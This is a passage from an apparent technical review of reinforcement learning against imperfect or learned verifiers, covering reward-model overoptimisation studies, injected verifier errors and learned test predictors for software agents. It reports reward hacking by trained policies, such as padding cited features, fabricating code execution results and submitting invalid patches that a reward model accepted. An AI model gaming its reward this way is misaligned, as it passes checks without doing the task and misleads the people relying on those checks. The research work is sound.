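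In another respect the formula is too pessimistic for software agents. It allows a reward at every step, so an early wrong prediction can affect many later rewards. A software agent typically gets one reward, at the end. If that reward lies between 0 and 1, a wrong prediction can change it by at most 1, and over $n$ steps the learned environment misjudges any policy's value by at most $n\delta$, so no disagreement larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible while $n\delta \le \varepsilon$. With the same 1% error and tolerance of 0.1, this allows 10 steps, and 50 steps would require an error of at most 0.2% on every step. These figures count only errors in predicting the environment. If a learned model also writes the final test report, as in SWE-World, its scoring errors add to the total.

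## Experiments in which the true reward is known for every output

The theorems don't determine how soon a particular learned substitute will fail. To measure this, researchers need the true reward of every output that training produces, so they work in settings where it is very easy to compute, such as arithmetic, short programs with tests, or access rules with few enough cases to list them all. In the best-known of these experiments, another language model serves as the true verifier.

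### A reward model in place of human judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a policy to maximise the score of a reward model, which stands in for people by learning from their comparisons to predict which of two replies they would choose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far a policy can be optimised this way before quality falls. Collecting human judgments across many runs would have been too expensive, so the study replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its replies with the gold model.

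They did this in two ways, by best-of-$n$ selection and by reinforcement learning. Picking the best of $n$ replies moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

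The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ is how fast further optimisation undoes the rise.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$, so true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a gain of $\beta d$. The gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

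If best-of-$n$ has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ (invented values), true reward peaks at $d = 2$, a KL of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 replies. The whole gain is lost only at about 24 million replies. Best-of-$n$ therefore optimises rather gently, and reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

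The curves show averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answers selected from the smallest samples were poor. The proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, it gave the highest score to an answer about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy reward than "A sponge" but a lower true reward. Among 30,000, it gave the highest score to an answer about potholes, which the gold model also scored higher than "A sponge". The experiment treats the gold model's score as the true reward, but the gold model is also a fallible reward model.

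### Why true reward falls, and what changes the peak

Noise alone would not produce a peak. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting outputs with high proxy rewards then raises the true reward by a fixed fraction of the rise in proxy reward,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

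If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of error makes the gain smaller than the proxy reward suggests, but more optimisation never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

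With larger proxies, the true reward peaked at a larger $d$. In reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ decreased as proxy size increased. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raise the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved true reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

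A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy faster than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL and its proxy gap was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without raising the true reward, so its effect was much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. A safe KL limit measured with best-of-$n$ is therefore a poor guide for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

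The curve also predicts the effect of retraining the proxy during a run. If developers retrain it $k$ times at equal distances, true reward at the end should be higher by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same after each retraining and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derive one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL limit, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true reward, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are normally distributed, the gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

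$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines a limit from the KL constraint with a limit from the data. A policy that stays within a KL of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and they provide no information about any other responses. At best, the policy can pick the highest-reward response among those $2pM$, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean if rewards are normally distributed.

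With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 comparisons, the data limit the reward to $3.3\sigma$, and a KL above 5.3 cannot raise that limit. A million comparisons would raise the limit to $4.5\sigma$ and the largest useful KL to 9.9, so a hundred times as much data allows about a third more reward.

The theorem gives an upper bound that levels off as the KL grows but does not fall. It therefore shows that a KL much beyond $\log(pM)$ is useless, but the evidence that it is harmful comes from experiments.

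Aouad and colleagues tested how the true reward depends on the amount of proxy training data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest true reward reached when the proxy selected among up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but the returns to more data clearly diminish fast.

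These experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed pool without training a policy, so nobody has yet tested the KL limit in reinforcement learning. The theory also counts pairwise comparisons, while most learned substitutes for test suites or simulators are trained on individual pass-or-fail verdicts.

### A true reward computed exactly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a true reward that a program can compute exactly, instead of a gold model. In its access-control tasks, a list of rules allows or blocks an agent's tool call based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check every one. The policy model receives the call, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

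The true reward measures whether the explanation names the features that caused the decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is their F1 score, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 but its precision was 3/8, giving a true reward of 0.55.

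The researchers then built seven flawed substitutes for this reward:

- The sufficiency reward checks whether the cited features are sufficient and ignores superfluous ones.
- The recall-only reward leaves out precision.
- The outcome-only reward checks the words "allowed" or "blocked" and ignores the reasons.
- The noisy reward randomly changes which features count as cited, with a fixed probability for each feature.
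- The coarse reward treats related features as the same.
- The stale reward uses a rule list with one rule missing.
- In the last one, Anthropic's Claude Haiku identifies the cited features instead of a fixed program.

Only the last is a learned model. The others imitate mistakes that people make when they write verifiers by hand.

Before training, the researchers audited each substitute on texts they had written from templates, so they knew which features each text cited. Some texts gave the correct reasons, while others gave half of them, all ten features, only irrelevant features, no reasons or the wrong decision. They used the scores to calculate *selection error*, the probability that, of two texts with different true rewards, the substitute scores the worse one higher, with ties counting as half. For a pass-or-fail true reward, this is 1 minus the AUC. They also calculated the *signed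 gap*, which is the proxy gap on these texts. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier *optimistic* if its signed gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative.

Each run started with a 4-billion-parameter language model that already scored 0.731 on held-out cases and trained it for 150 steps using group-relative advantages. With the exact reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905, a mean of 0.871. Where the table gives two values, they come from runs with different random seeds.

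| Training reward | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without an update (of 150) | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
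| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

### Padding, saturation, dilution and no harm

With the sufficiency reward, the policy learned to pad the set of cited features, because citing more features can only make the set more sufficient. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and proxy reward ended at 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In the other run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a check on length would have missed the problem. The recall-only reward led to the same behaviour, with a final proxy reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692.

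The outcome-only reward saturated because nearly every explanation already contained the right decision. Nearly every group of outputs therefore got identical rewards, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. True reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value. The main drawback of the outcome-only reward here was that it did not produce the improvement that the exact reward would have.

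Noise weakened the training signal. With 5% noise per feature, true reward still rose to 0.821. Each explanation has ten features, so 15% noise per feature changed the scores of about 80% of explanations, and true reward fell below its starting value. The results also depended heavily on the optimiser. With an earlier version of the training code, which had a higher learning rate and no limit on gradient size, true reward fell to 0.083 at the same 15% noise. With that code, training failed on one seed even with the exact reward, ending at 0.401.

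The stale and coarse rewards and the Claude Haiku judge did little or no harm. The stale reward was far too low on average, but it ranked outputs in nearly the right order, and ranking matters most under GRPO-style training. One of the two coarse runs, however, lost slightly more than the researchers' limit for calling a substitute harmless.

### Predicting the outcome before training

The audit figures distinguish these outcomes fairly well. Substitutes with a selection error below 0.1 did little damage. Among those with a larger error, the optimistic ones led to padding or saturation, and the pessimistic ones led to dilution. Telling padding from saturation also requires a short trial run to measure how often all outputs in a group get the same reward.

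Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the size of the damage, meaning the final true reward with the exact verifier minus that with the substitute. If $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that produce an update,

$$\text{damage} \approx c\,s\,u,$$

with $c = 1.81$ for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run this gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 = 0.207$, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

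The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers calculated the selection errors in the formula after these runs had finished. They had written down the padding prediction beforehand, but without a timestamp. The claim that optimistic verifiers do more damage also needs qualifying, because the sufficiency reward and the 15% noise had almost the same selection error and did almost the same damage, about 0.22 and 0.21. The optimistic verifier comes out worse in the formula because it did its damage in little more than half as many updates.

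The judge's signed gap was negative on the template texts, but on the policy's own outputs at the start of training, the judge gave an average score of 0.884 when the true average was 0.731. A verifier can score one set of texts too low and another too high, and, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes, only its errors on the policy's own outputs enter the gradient. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected the judge's high scores to lead to hacking, but the policy reached 0.865. The judge's low selection error predicted this result correctly, though in only one run.

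### What did not replicate

The researchers then rewrote the training code in another framework and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, using two models of about 4 billion parameters and several adapter and precision settings. They committed to their predictions in advance. The four outcomes appeared again. The sufficiency reward did some damage in all ten new comparisons, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them.

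The size of the damage did not replicate. It was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. The formula had predicted 0.311 for the first new sufficiency run and 0.389 for the outcome-only reward, but the results were 0.084 and 0.033. The researchers tested whether the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision of the model or adapter, or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did. They withdrew any claim that the constants apply elsewhere.

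One test suggests that a policy has to be good enough at the task before it can exploit the flaw. The sufficiency reward did almost no damage to a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, when its control run reached only 0.672. After longer initial training raised the control score to 0.764, the sufficiency reward lowered the model's score by 0.087.

The new runs also showed a difference between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers, and they are better evidence for it than the original runs. In the two seeds that most closely matched the original setup, the sufficiency reward reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093, while 15% noise reduced it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The estimated ratio between the two constants was 3.2, but its 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

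### Random errors

Noise was harmful in some of these runs, but other researchers have found that training can tolerate a lot of it. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they made a new random draw for each group of 16 programs and reversed all of the group's results with probability $p$. They then evaluated the model on 90 other problems, using the correct results.

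Performance averaged over two late checkpoints stayed within one percentage point of training without noise at every noise level $p$ up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The best score in a run dropped by an average of 8 points at 40% noise and 30 points at 50%.

The reason lies in how GRPO computes its advantages. Reversing a whole group replaces each reward $r$ with $1 - r$, which turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. On average the advantage is

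$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At $p = 0.2$ the average update is 60% of its normal size and still points in the right direction, and at $p = 0.5$ it is zero. This calculation is approximate because of clipping. The model still improved somewhat at $p = 0.5$ because a separate penalty for leaving out the code block remained intact.

Errors that affect single programs are a little worse than errors that affect whole groups, since they can put a wrong program above a correct one in the same group. With 10% noise, Qwen3-8B ended at 0.863 with the results of single programs reversed and at 0.883 with whole groups reversed. In both cases, a program's expected reward is $p + (1-2p)r$, where $p$ is the error rate and $r$ is the true reward, so correct programs still score higher on average. Because the errors are random, the policy can't learn to write programs that reliably trigger them.

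*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites this work as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise, as do Arunkumar and colleagues. Plesner and colleagues themselves decline to name a threshold. At 20% noise, their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and most of their other comparisons are based on one or two runs.

In the same paper, the researchers also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison cannot show which difference between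 them mattered.

### Systematic errors

The errors of real verifiers do not average out in this way, because a test suite that misses a bug misses it every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested such errors one at a time on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers modified a correct verifier so that it accepted or rejected answers with a particular feature, then used it to train two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The models started at about 20% correct and reached 90% when trained with the unmodified verifier.

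Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using that format and then learned to add. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. One model switched to Chinese, and the other repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified its answers as English. Both then improved at the task.

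Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, so almost every output got the full reward and learning stopped at a mediocre level. When the verifier accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", performance also levelled off early. When the trigger word was "python", performance fell almost to zero. The model had learned to write code-like text and then make up the result of running it. For the sum above, it gave −033.054 instead of 79.637.

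The researchers explain the difference between the two words with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*. It is the average advantage, calculated from the true reward, of the outputs that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs with trigger $t$ and $A^*$ is the true advantage. Outputs that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, while outputs with "python" did not. The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually died out before they could do harm.

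This fits well with the theory, which predicts that true reward falls when its covariance with the proxy is negative. True advantages average zero, so a trigger's frequency times its conditional advantage equals the covariance between the trigger and the true advantage. The researchers could therefore use the starting model's outputs to estimate the trigger's contribution to the covariance between proxy and true reward.

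Another experiment shows why a verifier's starting error rate is a poor guide to the results of training. The researchers changed the verifier that accepted close answers to accept only those above the true value, or only those below it. This halved the range of accepted errors, so the verifier started with fewer false positives. But the results were worse, especially for the larger model, probably because training now pushed its answers steadily in one direction.

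It is less clear how often real verifiers cause this kind of failure. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, which found that 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accept at least one wrong solution. As noted above, however, the share of false positives did not grow in that paper's training runs. A systematic error is not always easy to learn, since a bug that one test suite misses may be of no use on the next task.

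### False positives against false negatives

These studies seem to disagree about whether false positives or false negatives are worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, false positives could ruin a run, while false negatives only slowed it down. But Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) found false negatives more damaging when they injected random errors while training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

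Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between random and systematic errors. Systematic false negatives reward the policy for finding another way to give the correct answer, while systematic false positives reward it for producing more of the same wrong answers. The policy can't learn to avoid or exploit random errors, and a given increase in either error rate lowers Youden's index by the same amount.

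However, false negatives and false positives that occur at the same rate can corrupt different numbers of verdicts. If a policy is right 80% of the time, a 20% false-negative rate corrupts 16% of all verdicts, while a 20% false-positive rate corrupts 4%. This could be why false negatives mattered more on school mathematics, where language models do well. On tasks the policy rarely solves, most of the corrupted verdicts would be false positives at the same rates.

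Plesner and colleagues also varied the two rates separately, but their design could not have shown a difference between the effects of the two. They decided at random, once for each group, whether to turn all passes into fails and whether to turn all fails into passes. If only one of these happened, all rewards in the group became equal and there was no update. If both happened, all advantages changed sign. Exchanging the two rates does not change the probability of either outcome, as they point out.

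### From small settings to real ones

Small settings are good for testing general claims because the researcher controls the error and sees the true reward at every step. One run that starts with a lower error rate than another but ends with a worse result is enough to refute the claim that the starting rate decides the outcome. Estimating how much damage a verifier will do in a different setting is much harder. Arunkumar and colleagues could not carry their estimate over to a second version of the same experiment.

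The policies in these studies had at most 9 billion parameters and wrote single answers without using tools. An agent that works over many steps has more ways to influence the verifier's input. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that can. The injected errors were also mostly simple and introduced one at a time, whereas a learned substitute has many flaws at once, which nobody has listed in advance.

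Arunkumar and colleagues tried to get closer to practice by converting 14 public access policies into the same format. In the audit of these policies, the outcome-only reward again ranked explanations no better than chance, and the sufficiency reward was again too high. Training on them was inconclusive because real decisions usually depended on only one or two features. The starting model therefore already scored 0.759, and more than half of the training steps with the exact reward produced no update.

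The researchers also tested the models from the original experiment on five of these policies. The model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Yet it had the highest average F1, 0.779, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. The exact score was correct for every explanation, but its average did not reveal the padding, which was visible only in the separate precision and recall figures.

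## Software agents trained on predicted test results

A software agent reads files, edits them and runs programs for dozens of steps before it submits a patch. Its true verifier is usually the repository's test suite. Researchers have tried two ways of training such agents with learned predictions. SWE-World, published in February 2026, predicts everything the agent's programs would print, as well as the final test report. SWE-RM, published in December 2025, runs the agent in a real environment and predicts only whether the patch would pass the tests.

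### What a test run requires

To test a patch, a developer uses the repository's container to run the tests that the fix should make pass, along with tests that already passed and must keep passing, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything else. In the tasks that Sun and colleagues collected from GitHub, the average fix had to make two failing tests pass and keep 42 others passing. If any of these tests fails, the reward is 0.

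Reinforcement learning with real execution requires many containers. Each update in SWE-World's training used 32 tasks with four attempts at each, and an attempt could last up to 150 turns or 90 minutes. Running those attempts in containers would take 128 sessions per update, and someone would also have to store and distribute the container images and deal with any that break.

The need for working containers also limits the supply of tasks. SWE-Gym, a public collection, has 2,400 tasks from 11 repositories, and SWE-rebench has 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories. Sun and colleagues dropped the requirement that the code run and obtained 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories.

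### How SWE-World replaces the container

Suppose the agent receives a bug report. It searches the code and opens a few files, whose contents come from a real file system. It then writes a short script to reproduce the bug, which the file system stores. When the agent tries to run the script, nothing is executed. Instead, a language model reads the code and predicts the printed output, the error messages and the exit code, which indicates success or failure. The agent edits the source files, runs more commands and submits a patch. A second language model then predicts the test report and gives a reward of 1 if every required test passes in that report, and 0 otherwise.

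Both predictors receive information that the agent doesn't. They are given the reference patch, which is the known correct fix, and a summary that the large language model GLM-4.6 wrote of the bug and its fix. They also receive the agent's changes so far, the command and the code that it would run. The reward model receives the tests as well. Its task is therefore partly to compare the agent's patch with the reference patch, which is easier than judging the agent's patch from the code alone.

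This design works only for issues that someone has already fixed. The agent isn't given the reference patch, but the model that predicts test results is, so its error messages may hint at the fix. Sun and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

The predictors learned from real executions. Sun and colleagues ran two strong agents on tasks that had working containers and logged each command's output and each final patch's test results. This gave 26,000 examples for the command predictor and 21,000 for the reward model, half of them passes. They then showed a larger reasoning model each example with its true result and asked it to derive the result step by step as if it were unknown. After removing derivations that were invalid or gave the answer away, they trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to write the reasoning before the prediction. SWE-World therefore still needs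 containers to collect the log, but not while the agent trains.

### How accurate the predictions are

Sun and colleagues compared the predicted verdicts with real test results on patches for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 GitHub issues from 12 Python repositories. They also tested two general models that had the same information but no special training. The last column can be calculated from the other three, which imply that about 55% of the patches passed.

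| Reward model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 44% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.836 | 31% |
| Trained, 32 billion parameters | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 27% |
| Trained, 72 billion parameters | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 27% |

The 72-billion-parameter model was barely more accurate than GLM-4.7, but it accepted fewer failing patches. Even with the answer key, it misjudged almost one patch in four. The reinforcement learning runs used the 32-billion-parameter model. If its error rates stayed the same on tasks that an agent solves 10% of the time, only about 24% of the patches it accepted would be correct.

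Sun and colleagues tested the command predictor by having a fixed agent, MiniMax-M2.1, attempt the same 500 issues with real and with predicted output, then running the real tests on its final patches. The agent resolved 68.4% of the issues with real output, 60.2% with the larger predictor and 55.2% with the smaller one, which was also used in the reinforcement learning runs. Only the source of the output differed, so wrong predictions lowered the agent's resolution rate by 8 to 13 percentage points. The agent had not been trained in SWE-World, so these figures measure how much the predictions mislead a competent agent, but not what an agent would learn from them.

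### What the training achieved

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example trajectories. Strong agents attempted tasks inside SWE-World, and Sun and colleagues kept 5,700 trajectories whose patches the reward model had accepted. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 52.0%, as measured by real tests. Reinforcement learning against the predicted verdicts then raised the score to 55.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 25.6% after fine-tuning and 30.0% after reinforcement learning.

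Most of the larger model's improvement therefore came from imitating stronger agents, with the reward model used only as a filter. For a matched comparison at this stage, Sun and colleagues collected another 5,700 trajectories from the same agents with real execution. The model trained on them reached 51.4%, compared with 52.2% for the model trained on simulated trajectories. The difference is four issues out of 500, so the two kinds of data were about equally useful.

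SWE-World reports no matched comparison with reinforcement learning on real tests, although one was possible because all the tasks in that stage came from public collections that have containers. It instead compares its agent with other published models. The best of these, FrogBoss-32B, scored 54.6% after training with real execution, but it had different training data and tools, and the gap between the two agents is only two issues. The 3-point gain from reinforcement learning (15 issues) therefore has no baseline, and real tests might have produced a gain of 1 point or of 10. Because all the tasks had containers, nobody has tried this kind of reinforcement learning on repositories that don't build, although access to them is one of the main arguments for SWE-World.

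### The run that failed

Sun and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave its verdict without writing any reasoning first. After about step 20, the agent's trajectories suddenly became much shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. In the main run, trajectories shortened only gradually while the reward rose. The published curves show predicted reward and number of turns but no real test results, so the sudden drop in length is the main visible sign that the agent was exploiting the reward model.

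Reasoning made the verdicts much more accurate. When Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 examples, the one with reasoning had an accuracy of 0.712 and the one without had 0.578. Since 55% of the patches in the set pass, accepting every patch would score about 0.55, so the model without reasoning had learned very little about which patches work.

Reasoning by the command predictor raised the fixed agent's resolve rate only slightly, from 55.2% to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent can often recover from a slightly wrong output by running another command, whereas one misjudged test can reverse the reward. If so, a developer with limited computing power should prioritize reasoning about the final test results over reasoning about intermediate command outputs.

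Shum and colleagues, however, trained software agents successfully with a reward model that writes no reasoning. It outputs a single YES or NO token and never sees a reference patch. They trained it on about 100,000 trajectories, nearly five times the number of verdicts Sun and colleagues used. The extra data may make up for the missing reasoning, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

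### Selecting attempts and rewarding them

Shum and colleagues' two early reward models were almost equally good at selecting among finished attempts, but reinforcement learning was stable only with the first. This can happen because selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, while training uses every score. In the following invented example, two reward models, X and Y, score four patches for one issue.

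| Patch | Real tests | Score from X | Advantage under X | Score from Y | Advantage under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.88 |
| 2 | pass | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.1 | −1.69 |
| 3 | fail | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| 4 | fail | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.24 |

Both models select patch 1, so they look equally good by that measure. But training with rewards from Y makes both failing patches more likely, and it lowers the probability of the second correct patch almost twice as strongly as it raises that of the first.

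The actual models showed a similar difference. Shum and colleagues looked at the models' scores on eight issues with 32 attempts each. The first model mostly scored successful attempts high and failed ones low, while the second often did the reverse, which fits its lower AUC and larger calibration error.

Both models were trained on 20,000 trajectories, but the mixtures differed. The first model's data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and several task collections. The second model's data had four failures for every success, came from one collection and included no attempts by the agents it would later score. The comparison doesn't isolate which of these differences caused the instability. In separate tests, Shum and colleagues found that a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures generally worked best, and that mixing data from the scored agent with data from another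 agent gave a higher AUC than either source alone.

They also offer a mathematical argument for why AUC and calibration matter. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an attempt $\tau$ changes the policy by an amount proportional to its reward. Write $s(\tau)$ for the reward model's score and $c(\tau)$ for the true verdict, 1 or 0. Training follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big] \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\big],$$

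where $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. A failed attempt outscores a successful one in a share 1 − AUC of pairs (ignoring ties), and Shum and colleagues argue that these reversed pairs push the policy the wrong way. They also argue that perfect calibration makes the two averages equal, so that the reward model introduces no systematic error.

The argument has a gap, because calibration makes the two averages equal only if, among attempts with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction of the update. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a reward model gives 0.9 to every attempt at an easy task and 0.1 to every attempt at a hard one. The reward model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90. But all attempts at the same task get the same score, whether they succeed or fail,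 so group-based training produces no update.

This matters because Shum and colleagues calculated a single AUC over all 16,000 attempts at 500 issues, whereas GRPO and similar methods compare only attempts at the same task. An average of the AUCs for each task would be closer to what the optimiser uses. Best-of-several selection also compares attempts at the same task, so it would reveal the problem in this example, where the reward model would select no better than chance.

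SWE-World's reward model raised its agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2% by choosing the best of eight attempts, while two verifiers from other projects reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. But the reward model's input includes the reference patch and the tests. An open issue has no reference patch, so a developer couldn't get the same benefit in normal use. SWE-RM, which uses neither the patch nor the tests, raised one agent's score from 51.6% to 62.0% and a stronger one's from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 attempts.

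### Learned, test-based and combined rewards

Shum and colleagues also ran the comparison that SWE-World lacks, but only for the final verdict. They trained the same 30-billion-parameter agent with different rewards, always in real containers and with 16 attempts per task. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole trajectories instead of single tokens, with no KL penalty.

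One run used SWE-RM's score alone and another used the test results alone. A third combined them. With $s$ between 0 and 1 as SWE-RM's score, the combined reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish,} \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A patch that passes gets a reward of at least 1 and a patch that fails gets at most 1, so SWE-RM can never rank a failing patch above a passing one. It only separates passes from other passes and failures from other failures. This matters most on hard tasks. If all 16 attempts finish but fail, the tests alone produce no update, while the combined reward still favours the attempts that SWE-RM scores higher, so the update depends entirely on the learned model. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also turns small differences in score into large advantages, so the difference between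 scores of 0.02 and 0.04 can move the policy as much as the difference between a pass and a fail.

Shum and colleagues report that an agent trained on a reward combining test results with SWE-RM, a learned model, scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. The combined reward saves nothing on testing, because the developer still has to run every test.

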